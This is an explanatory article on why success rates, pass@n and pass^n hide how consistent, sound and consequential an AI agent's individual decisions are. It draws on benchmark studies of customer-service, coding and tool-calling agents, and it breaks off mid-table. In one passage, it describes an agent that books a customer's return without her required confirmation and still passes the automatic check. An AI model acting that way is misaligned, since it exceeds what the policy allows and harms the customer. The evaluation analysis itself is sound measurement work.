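# What success rates and pass@n leave out about the individual decisions of AI agents

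## What success rates, pass@n and pass^n record about a run of many steps

An AI agent is a language model or other trained policy that takes an action, receives the result and acts again until the task is over. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. The usual figures are the success rate (the share of attempts that pass), pass@n (the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds) and pass^n (the probability that all n succeed). All three describe complete attempts, which may each involve dozens of decisions. They don't measure how good those decisions were or whether the agent would make them again.

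*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which one language model plays the customer and another is the agent. In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever saves her more money. In a single attempt, the agent has to find her account, open the order, look up prices, work out how much each option saves, tell her, get her confirmation and call the tool that books the return.

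Each of these is a *step*, meaning one decision by the agent and the response of the environment (here, the shop's database and the customer). A *run* is one complete attempt at the task; papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or an episode. The *history* at a given step is everything the agent has seen and done in the run so far. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks of the same type, writes the history as (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ), with alternating observations o and actions a. The agent chooses its next action from this list alone, and it can see the database only through its tools.

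When the conversation with Mei Davis ends, a program compares the final database with the one correct database and checks that the agent told her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, so a single bit summarizes everything the agent did during the run.

### The three figures and their estimators

Suppose the agent has a fixed probability p of succeeding at one particular task, and suppose its runs are independent. Then:

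- the success rate, also called pass@1, is p;
- pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)^n;
- pass^n is p^n.

Many papers write k where these formulas have n. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) states explicitly that the last formula requires independent attempts. Meeting that condition takes some engineering. Li and colleagues reset the whole task before each attempt, because attempts that share database rows or leftover side effects would make the repeated-run figures unreliable.

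Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate the figures from m recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The estimators are

- pass@n ≈ 1 − C(m−c, n)/C(m, n)
- pass^n ≈ C(c, n)/C(m, n)

Both metrics consider every possible group of n runs from a task's m recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Pass@n is the fraction of groups with at least one success. It equals 1 − C(m−c, n)/C(m, n), where C(m−c, n)/C(m, n) is the fraction of groups that contain only failures. Pass^n is the fraction of groups that contain only successes, C(c, n)/C(m, n). A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks.

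Pass@n comes from code generation, where Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019. They generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed the unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that this count could vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. They instead generated 200 programs per problem and proved that the group formula above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

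A gain of that size is useful only if there is a way to tell which of the hundred programs is correct. In code generation, unit tests do this. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best sample when an oracle that knows the tests picks it, and they also tested selection without the oracle. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the program, but 44.5% when the pick was the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, also depended on the number of samples. For one of the smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a more varied set of programs is more likely to contain a correct one. This is partly why some people read pass@n as a measure of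 exploration, though others dispute this.

Customer service has no such oracle. A shop cannot issue Mei Davis eight different refunds and keep the right one, and it must also serve the next customer correctly. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k to measure reliability, alongside pass@k, which measures discovery. In 2024, gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs but scored around 25% on pass^8.

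The gap is still wide for newer models. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download, had a success rate of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%.

These averages also reflect how success is spread over tasks, which the success rate does not. If Qwen3.8-27B had the same 51.7% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.517^20, or about two in a million. Its actual pass^20 is almost 11% because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against putting a benchmark's overall success rate into the formulas; pass@n and pass^n have to be computed for each task and then averaged. On any single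 task, the two figures add no information beyond p, which fully determines both curves. More runs only make the estimate of p more precise.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities, give a case that shows how far apart the two figures can lie. An agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and n is 8. Then

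pass@8 ≈ 1 − C(2, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1 − 0 = 100%

pass^8 ≈ C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45 ≈ 2.2%

A reader who knows that pass^n is p^n might expect 0.8^8 instead, which is 16.8%. Both numbers come from the same ten runs.

The two calculations differ in whether the same run can count twice. The group formula draws eight different runs from the ten. There are 45 ways to do that, and only one leaves out both failures. Calculating 0.8^8 is equivalent to drawing eight times from the ten runs and putting each one back, so the same success can be drawn repeatedly. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, reusing a recorded run is no substitute for a new one, and 0.8^8 is too high on average.

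We can check this with p = 0.8. Ten runs then give ten successes with probability 10.7%, nine with probability 26.8% and eight with probability 30.2%. For these three outcomes the group formula gives 100%, 20% and 2.2%, and for fewer than eight successes it gives zero. The weighted average is 16.8%, which is exactly the true value, 0.8^8. The shortcut (c/10)^8, averaged over all possible values of c, gives 28.7%.

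Agarwal and colleagues take the 2.2% too literally when they read it as the chance that eight users in a row get good service. With ten runs and n = 8, the estimator can take only four values (0, 2.2%, 20% and 100%). It is right on average but can be far off in any one case. It is still a sensible choice for a benchmark, where errors on hundreds of tasks partly cancel. If all we know is that this one agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, 16.8% is the better guess, with a wide margin either way. The pass@8 figure is just as coarse. It is 100% for anything from three to ten successes, so an agent that fails seven runs out of ten gets the same score as one that never fails.

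### Stability, quality and consequence

Nothing so far describes the individual steps. We can ask at least three questions about a single decision, and the answer to one need not determine the others.

*Decision stability* is how often the agent chooses an equivalent action when someone samples it again from the same history. Two differently worded requests for Mei Davis's order number are equivalent for most purposes. *Decision quality* is how good the chosen action is by a stated standard, such as the shop's written policy, whether or not the agent would choose it again. The *consequence* of a decision is how much it changes the chance that the run succeeds.

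The *prefix value* of a history is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with the steps it has left. A decision has consequences to the extent that the available actions lead to histories with different prefix values. Agarwal and colleagues estimate something close to prefix value by saving the state of a simulation at each required intermediate point, starting new continuations from it (eight by default) and counting the successes. In one of their tests, the estimate at the weakest point was 0.375, with no adversary interfering. They present this as brittleness within a run that pass^k alone cannot measure.

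Mei Davis's refund shows that a decision's stability across runs, its quality and its effect on the score can vary independently. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. If in every run the agent books the return without asking her, that decision is perfectly stable and bad, but it doesn't affect the score, because Yao and colleagues' check examines the database and the amounts. They acknowledge that such a run can pass. If the agent sometimes opens the order first and sometimes looks up the prices first, stability is low, but either choice is fine. If it occasionally books the exchange before working out the two amounts, it uses up the only change the order allows, and the prefix value immediately drops to zero.

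Small differences can also have large consequences when neither choice looks bad. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding agent on the same task, at a temperature of zero, where in theory the output should not vary. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then one agent searched for a piece of code in a file whose location it had assumed, and the other searched the whole directory. The first later inserted its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Searching the assumed file was reasonable, and it was the correct file. One pair of runs cannot establish that the choice of search caused the different outcomes, though. That would require returning to the point where the runs diverged and continuing many times from each choice.

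Separate batches of trials can agree on which remedy is best even when the remedy rarely works. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 tasks in which an agent had already failed, froze each at the point of failure and tried three remedies: retrying, verifying the result, or replacing the agent. They then compared separate batches of trials and counted how often both batches had the same winning remedy, or the same tie for best. For one model, with a single trial per remedy, the batches agreed 85.4% of the time, but every agreement was a three-way tie in which all the remedies had failed. The winning remedies succeeded 1.4% of the time in fresh trials.

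This is agreement between batches of trials, not an agent repeating its own choice, but the same mistake is possible. Xu and colleagues also prove that small samples are not the cause. Two remedies that work 90% and 80% of the time produce exactly the same pattern of winners and ties, at every sample size, as two that work 20% and 10% of the time. Swapping successes and failures turns the first pair into remedies that work 10% and 20% of the time, so each lead passes to the other remedy but stays the same size. Relabelling the two remedies then restores the original pattern. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at how often the remedies work.

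### Two agents with the same curves

The same problem appears in the run-level figures, and a small model makes it exact. Take a task of T = 10 steps. At each step the agent goes wrong with probability e. After a wrong step it recovers with probability r, where recovery means getting back to a course that can still succeed. A step ruins the run only if the agent goes wrong and then does not recover, which has probability e(1 − r). The agent must get through all ten steps, so

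success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))^10

Agent A makes an error at 2.2% of its steps (e = 0.022) and cannot repair any of them (r = 0). Agent B makes an error at 30% of its steps (e = 0.30) but repairs 92.6% of them (r = 0.926).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going wrong at a step | 2.2% | 30% |
| Chance of recovering from a wrong step | 0% | 92.6% |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
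| pass^3 | 51% | 51% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 17% |
| Successful runs without any wrong step | 100% | 3.5% |
| Success rate if recovery becomes impossible | 80% | 2.8% |

Before rounding, the success rates are 80.1% and 79.9%. If r were 0.92667, they would be equal, and both agents would have the same pass@n and pass^n for every n. Even a million runs of each agent would then not distinguish them by these measures, although nearly all of B's successes contain at least one mistake and none of A's do.

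The difference between A and B starts to affect the success rate in the last row. If B loses its ability to recover, it has to get all ten steps right the first time, and its success rate falls to about 3% (0.7^10). A never relied on recovery, so it stays at 80%. A partial loss also lowers B's success rate, to 54% if r drops from 0.926 to 0.8 and to 20% if r drops to 0.5.

How easily an agent can recover depends on the task as much as on the agent. In the refund case, an agent that opens the wrong order can simply open another one. An agent that books the wrong exchange has used up the order's only change. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, stress that restoring an agent's own state to an earlier point does not undo what it has already done to outside systems, and that a restored agent may even send a payment a second time. They studied 95 failed runs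 from six systems in which several agents work together, and judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. (All of these runs had failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover in general.)

A tight interaction budget (the maximum number of steps in a run) can have the same effect as an irreversible action. If the task needs ten correct steps, the budget is ten, and every repair uses up a step, then a single mistake makes B fail, and it again succeeds about 3% of the time. A team that tested both agents with a generous budget on tasks where mistakes can be repaired would therefore have no reason to prefer either, and could be badly surprised after moving B to a job that involves real payments.

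This deliberately crude model gives every step the same e and the same r, treats the steps as independent, and assumes that recovery takes no extra work. Real errors tend to persist. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first error typically came about a fifth of the way in, and the visible failure came much later, after other steps had built on that error. They also treat the plain product of per-step success probabilities as only a baseline, because an agent can recover and succeed after an error.

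However, run-level figures still don't determine the error and recovery rates of individual steps under more realistic assumptions. Even in the simple model, an 80% success rate over ten steps only gives e(1 − r) as about 0.022, which is one equation for two unknowns. If each step has its own error and recovery rate, there are twenty unknowns, and dependence between steps adds more. An agent that makes the same three mistakes in every run, and recovers from each with probability 0.928, also succeeds 80% of the time. So does an agent that handles nine steps flawlessly and fails at the remaining one in a fifth of its runs. An engineer could repair this last agent by working on one decision, whereas agent A would need a slight improvement at all ten, yet the two have the same success rate, pass@n and pass^n on this task.

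## Coding agents run ten times on the same tasks

The two runs that diverged after 93 tokens are among 60,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded to find out how much a coding agent's score depends on chance. They used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's overview, *SWE-bench Verified*. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and one report, and edits the code to solve the problem. A run succeeds if the edited code passes automated unit tests.

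The benchmark is no longer a good test of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. Contamination matters less when comparing runs of the same agent, although an agent that has memorized a fix will probably vary less than it would on unfamiliar tasks.

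An agent in this study is a model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding tasks, and Devstral-2 is a larger model that Mistral built for coding. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote. R2E-Gym has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. Each of the six agents attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs.

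Temperature controls how a model picks its next token. The model calculates a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and at temperature T it picks token i with probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an invented refund agent whose next token determines whether it looks up the order (score 2.5), escalates the case (1.35), asks a question (1.0) or denies the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the agent looks up the order 63.7% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. At T = 2 the figures are 45.3% and 7.9%, and at T = 0.5 they are 86.9% and 0.1%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

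### How far the scores moved

Each round consists of one attempt at each of the 500 tasks and gives one benchmark score. The table shows the average score over ten rounds and the standard deviation between rounds.

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Success rate at that temperature | Success rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
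| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten rounds beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Most researchers run only one round, so a published improvement of two or three points may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine rounds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, and 36 rounds to have the same chance of detecting one point.

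Newer agents also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, repeated its whole evaluation three times. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8. For comparison, the gaps between tiers of models start at about 0.05. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than the averages varied between pairings. Comparing two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

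A benchmark average hides most of the variation between runs, because a lucky success on one task offsets an unlucky failure on another. Pass@5 and pass^5 show some of it. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the probability that five runs on a task include both a success and a failure, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2.

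Bjarnason and colleagues report that the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym. This is surprising at temperature 0, the setting used for those runs, because five identical runs would gain nothing from retrying. Their introduction wrongly gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37.4 points.

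They also interpret Devstral-2's narrower gap as a sign of "more consistent solution strategies". The test results cannot show that, because Devstral-2 could fix the same bug in five different ways and pass every time.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the model's scores can still change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A server that runs a language model usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. The model then chooses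 every later token based on slightly different text.

The AI company Thinking Machines tested this by asking a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model gave 80 different answers. The engineers then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all thousand answers came out the same. The new version was slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

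How much this matters depends on the server. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's output changed from token 58 onwards when it ran in a batch of eight copies, but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a test of agents on clinical tasks, found that runs at temperature 0 were exactly repeatable when the server handled one request at a time. With other requests in progress, four of twelve test cases gave more than one answer in 20 attempts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics processors as causes of variation.

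Runs can also differ because of things outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a database or web page may have changed between two runs, a tool may fail, or the scaffold may give the model different retrieved material. A time limit can stop a run that would have finished on a faster machine. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, had fewer timeouts and less noise after version 4.0 adjusted the time, processing power and memory for each task. Bjarnason and colleagues excluded one source of variation by choosing scaffolds that keep the entire conversation instead of summarizing it. They did not measure how much each of the remaining sources contributes.

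Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread of scores in these runs. In all six pairings, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the suggested temperature. The widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, was for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation. But scores clearly still vary between rounds at temperature 0, so using that setting does not make a single round reliable.

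Turning off sampling can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks in nano-agent at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, and its success rate fell even more in R2E-Gym. These are success rates of single runs, so the advantage of the higher temperature doesn't come from having several attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues credit random exploration. Another possibility is that always choosing the most likely token makes the model repetitive, a known weakness that Hydari and Iqbal mention, which could leave an agent stuck repeating the same failed command. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The other two models' scores changed little, so sampling doesn't help every model.

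### Where two runs part

To see how the variation begins, Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs at the same task. Their measure, first-token divergence, is the position of the first token at which the two transcripts differ:

τ_div(i, j) = min{k : tₖⁱ ≠ tₖʲ},

where tₖⁱ is the k-th token of run i. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 after the shared prompt at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The split typically came within the first 1% of the run. They conclude that small early differences "cascade into fundamentally different solution strategies".

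We should expect two runs to split early even if the agent's decisions never change. Suppose the runs have a 1% chance of differing at each token, only because a thought can often be phrased in several natural ways. The probability that they still agree after k tokens is 0.99^k, which falls below one half at k = 69. In a run of 20,000 tokens, that is about the first 0.3%. In a longer run, the same split would come at an even smaller percentage, whether or not the actions differed.

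The first difference between runs may mean little. The thousand answers about Feynman were identical for 102 tokens, up to his place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true. The two Django runs from the previous section also first differed in wording. At token 94, in the reasoning before the model acts, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". They then issued different search commands. The wording may have influenced the choice of command, but the first difference would have been recorded at token 94 even if both agents had issued the same one.

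A late split doesn't guarantee good decisions either, because two runs can stay together while making the same mistake. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's runs stayed together about ten times longer, but the agent solved a third fewer tasks.

### Comparing actions instead of tokens

To say that agents used different strategies, we need evidence about what they did. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some from another set of coding runs, five by GLM-5.1 on each of 300 issues. It compares the sequences of actions and the changed files in each pair of runs. On the 37 issues that all five runs solved, the action sequences had an average similarity of 0.605 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap in changed files (files that both runs changed, divided by files that either changed) was 0.918. On the 212 issues that no run solved, the figures were 0.503 and 0.841. So runs that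 take quite different actions often end up editing the same files, even when the edit doesn't work, and early differences don't necessarily lead to different choices about what to repair.

The remaining 51 issues had both successes and failures, and Li, Yu and colleagues looked for the decision where the runs diverged. For each issue, they paired the successful and failed runs that were most similar, then excluded eight pairs in which the failed run had timed out or hit a technical error. They instructed a language model to compare the two transcripts and find the first difference that changed the course of the repair, ignoring wording and harmless changes of order. It found one in 40 of the 43 pairs, and a second model found one in 41. When both models found a difference, they placed it at exactly the same steps in nearly half the cases, which is unlikely to be chance because the transcripts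 have many steps.

Each model then judged the two next actions without knowing which run had succeeded or what either action had led to. The first model rated both actions as clearly or possibly reasonable in 31 of the 43 pairs, and the second did so in 26. Both models gave this rating to only 20 of the same pairs, and about 19 would be expected if they had picked 31 and 26 pairs at random. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that successful and failed runs often diverge at a choice between two reasonable actions, as in the Django case. The pairs are also a selected group, and nobody established that the choice caused the failure.

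The agents do sometimes act differently, but neither set of figures gives the probability that an agent would repeat a particular decision. The 60,000 runs show roughly how much the outcomes of these six pairings vary between attempts, including at temperature 0. Within a run, however, each decision depends on the history so far, and two runs usually have different histories once they have taken different actions or received different results. If one agent then opens a test file and the other edits the code, each may be doing what it would do every time given its own history. Finding out whether such a difference comes from chance or from the histories requires sampling again from one saved history, which Bjarnason and colleagues did not do.

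The first step is an exception because all ten runs at a task start from the same prompt, so their first actions are ten samples of a single decision. Bjarnason and colleagues compared only the tokens, but anyone with the transcripts could count how often the agent starts each task with an equivalent action. That person would first have to decide which actions count as equivalent. In the Django pair, the two search commands are interchangeable for finding the Paginator class, but the wider search may also find other code that affects the repair.

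## Whether service, search and tool-calling agents repeat their steps

It is easier to decide which actions count as equivalent when an agent works through a small set of tools. Each call has a name and a few arguments, such as an order number or a search query, so a program can compare calls across runs. Several studies have made such comparisons for agents that serve customers, search for facts or handle office tasks. Interest in this work grew from an earlier finding that these agents often fail to repeat a success.

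### Repeated success since τ-bench

τ-bench, the benchmark with Mei Davis's refund, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024 gpt-4o, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in only 35.2% of single runs in the airline tasks. It did better in retail, but there its success rate of about 61% fell to a pass^8 of about 25%.

That drop could occur even if gpt-4o always made the same choice when given the same history. A second language model played the customer at temperature 1.0, while gpt-4o, the agent, ran at temperature 0. The customer therefore worded the request differently from run to run, and the agent usually had a different history from its first decision onwards.

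Newer models still have the problem. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 passed 44 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs and 77 in none, which leaves 386 tasks with both results. GPT-6 Astra had only the fifth-best success rate, 58.31%, but the second-best pass^20, 46.89%. (These pass^20 figures raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, the shortcut that comes out too high on average. For GPT-5.2 it gives 11.75%, although only 8.7% of the tasks passed all 20 runs.)

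*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half of the tasks the agent works from a single assignment, and in the other half it also talks with a simulated manager who supplies information and changes instructions. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. The totals in the table cover both halves.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed in no attempt | In 1 to 7 attempts | In all 8 attempts |
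|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.8% | 16 | 21 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.0% | 15 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.5% | 12 | 37 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35.3% | 8 | 41 | 1 |

Grok has the lowest success rate but the highest pass@8, because it solved 42 of the 50 tasks at least once. Sol solved only 34 at least once but is far ahead on pass^8, which counts only tasks solved in all eight attempts. Which is better depends on whether anyone can check eight attempts and keep the right one, and a bank usually can't do that.

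These counts don't show which decision varied. In one task, the agent must settle the sale of a truck, divide the remaining money between two accounts and tell the customer truthfully whether the bank has released the truck's title. Opus and Gemini each passed in two of eight attempts. Opus divided the money correctly all eight times but reported the title's status correctly only four times, while Gemini divided the money correctly seven times and reported the status correctly five times. Sol never passed, although it reported the status correctly in every attempt.

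An agent can also repeat a mistake exactly. In another task, three business partners share assets worth $59,275, including an unpaid $275 debt. Gemini paid the wrong amounts in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, apparently because they left the debt out of the total. The wrong amounts were the same in all 15 attempts. Gemini was as consistent as Opus and Sol, which paid the right amounts in all 16 of their attempts.

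### Scores for outcomes and for paths

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed separate scores for how consistently an agent repeats its results and its actions. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They set the temperature to 0 for models that supported it.

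Their outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is symmetrical, so five failures also give 1. Another way to read it is through pairs of runs. Two runs of a task have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². At p = 0.8, two runs agree 68% of the time, and the score is again 0.36.

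Two agents with a success rate of 60% can therefore have very different scores. One that always solves the same 60% of the tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 if there are enough runs. With only five runs, the scores are somewhat too high. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0 but averages 0.2, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same outcome by chance. Like pass@n and pass^n, the score depends only on each task's p, so it doesn't reflect which steps the agent took.

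Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps of two runs with two path measures. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it equals 1 when the runs use every type in the same proportions and 0 when they have no type in common. The second compares the order of the actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.

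Suppose an agent processes Mei Davis's refund twice. In the first run, it finds the customer, opens the order, looks up the prices and books the return. In the second, it takes the same steps but looks up the prices before opening the order. Both runs contain the same four actions, so the frequency score is 1. The order score is 0.5, even though the customer wouldn't notice the difference, because turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four positions.

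All the models scored higher on frequency than on order. The order score can never be the higher of the two, because turning one sequence into another takes at least enough edits to even out how often each action occurs, and usually more to fix the order. Rabanser and colleagues call the gap a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of weak planning, but the experiment adds only the size of the gap, since its direction follows from the definitions. On Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA*, the public leaderboard for these measures, an agent that solves 71.5% of the tasks scores 0.72 for frequency and 0.54 for order. Some of the variation between runs may also come from the live web pages that GAIA agents visit.

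Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Low accuracy is probably another reason. The three most consistent agents on the leaderboard solve 34.7%, 20.0% and 28.1% of the tasks, and an agent that fails a task every time gets the maximum score for outcome consistency on that task. An agent with an overall success rate a cannot score below (2a − 1)², however its successes are spread. That minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 20% and 0.18 at 71.5%. Outcome consistency is therefore not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way.

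### The same tools with different arguments

In τ-bench the customer's wording varies, and on GAIA the web may change. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removes both sources of variation with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, making 1,140 runs. A typical task is to find Alice's address and email her to say that a meeting has moved.

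Yagubyan uses the same edit count as Rabanser and colleagues to compare the order of tool names. To compare arguments, Yagubyan takes the calls at the same position in two runs and divides the number of settings they share by the number of distinct settings in either call. If both runs create a calendar event for the same date and time but one calls it "Design Review" and the other "Review of design", the calls share two of four settings, which gives 0.5.

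Runs agreed more on the order of tools than on their arguments, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.69. Part of this gap comes from how the measures work, because two runs that call different tools at the same position rarely share any arguments there, and a single extra call early in one run puts every later call out of alignment. Yagubyan acknowledges that the two measures overlap in this way. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

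Combinations of model and task that scored at least 0.90 for agreement in tool order were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Agreement in arguments correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

That conclusion has two problems. With 114 combinations of model and task, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.30, and the upper end is almost as strong as the 0.32 correlation for tool order. The scoring also biases the comparison toward that conclusion. A run counts as correct only if it called every required tool, so a run that skips one both fails and lowers the agreement in tool order. The checks on arguments cover only a few key settings, such as the recipient and the date, and accept any reasonable wording elsewhere.

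In τ-bench, by contrast, arguments were a leading cause of failure. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail runs by gpt-4o and found that 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer. The agent usually called the right kind of tool. In one run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent chose the wrong item. Similarly, the attempts at the partners' payments in Bank-World were wrong because of the amounts. So variation in an argument may not matter in a search, where two queries can find the same record, but it does matter in a payment, where a different amount leaves a different balance.

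Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring only those steps. But the easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps make up most of a run. An early difference also may not last. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of when coding agents load stored instructions, notes that its results don't show whether an agent corrects a wrong first choice after reading what it has loaded.

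### Varied searches and hard questions

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or give its answer. Each model ran ten times on each question at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs, and Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used on each question.

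| Model | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more sequences | Correlation of sequences with accuracy, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
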